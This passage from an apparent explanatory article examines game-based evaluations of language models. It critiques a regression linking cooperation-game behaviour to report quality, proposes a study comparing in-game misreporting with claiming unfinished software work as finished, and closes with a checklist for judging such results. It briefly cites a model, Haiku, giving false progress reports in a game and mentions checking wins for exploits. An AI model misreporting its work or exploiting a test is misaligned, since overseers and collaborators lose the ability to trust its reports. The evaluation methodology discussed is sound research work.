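| More effort, when the least hard-working player limits everyone's earnings | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Taking more from a shared pool to improve one's own part of a joint product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more from a shared pool for oneself | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| The same, when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

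These results don't support a simple rule that cooperative models do better work, although the paper describes the games as robust predictors of performance. Models that put in more effort wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that took more for themselves in the game without punishment wrote much higher-quality reports, while those that took more in the game where players could punish each other wrote lower-quality ones. These two games are nearly identical, and when two predictors are closely related, a statistical model can give them large opposite effects that mean little separately.

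The results are probably also less certain than they look. The analysis has 3,473 observations, but each model's game scores are the same in all of its observations, so there are only 41 models to compare. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, which tends to make the margins of error too small. The researchers claim only an association, and acknowledge that some underlying ability could explain success in both the games and the reports.

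No published study appears to have tested whether models that lie or break promises in games are also less honest in ordinary work. Haiku's false reports about its barracks suggest a first test. A tester could compare how often each model misreports its progress to a teammate in TextCraft with how often it reports unfinished work as finished in a software project.

Such a study would need many models. With 18, the number in the TextCraft tournament, a correlation between the two rates would be statistically significant only if it were at least 0.47. The study would also need to adjust for general ability, because a weak model may make more mistakes in both settings without being dishonest in either.

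### A checklist for published results

- Could the model read the game and give legal orders? Look for a quiz on the state of the game and for the share of orders that failed.
- Where did the strategy come from? Read the prompt for hints, worked examples and handbooks.
- What happened when an opponent countered the model's usual plan, or when the rules changed?
- Did anyone check the wins for exploits, and compare the model's reasoning with answers that a program can calculate?
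- Did the testers try other instructions before concluding that the model couldn't do something?
- Does the ranking hold when the same game has different wording, labels and order of options?
- Were there enough games, and did the harness, settings and opponents stay the same? In StarSkirmish they all changed between versions.
- If the result is supposed to say something about teamwork or honesty outside the game, is there any evidence from outside the game?
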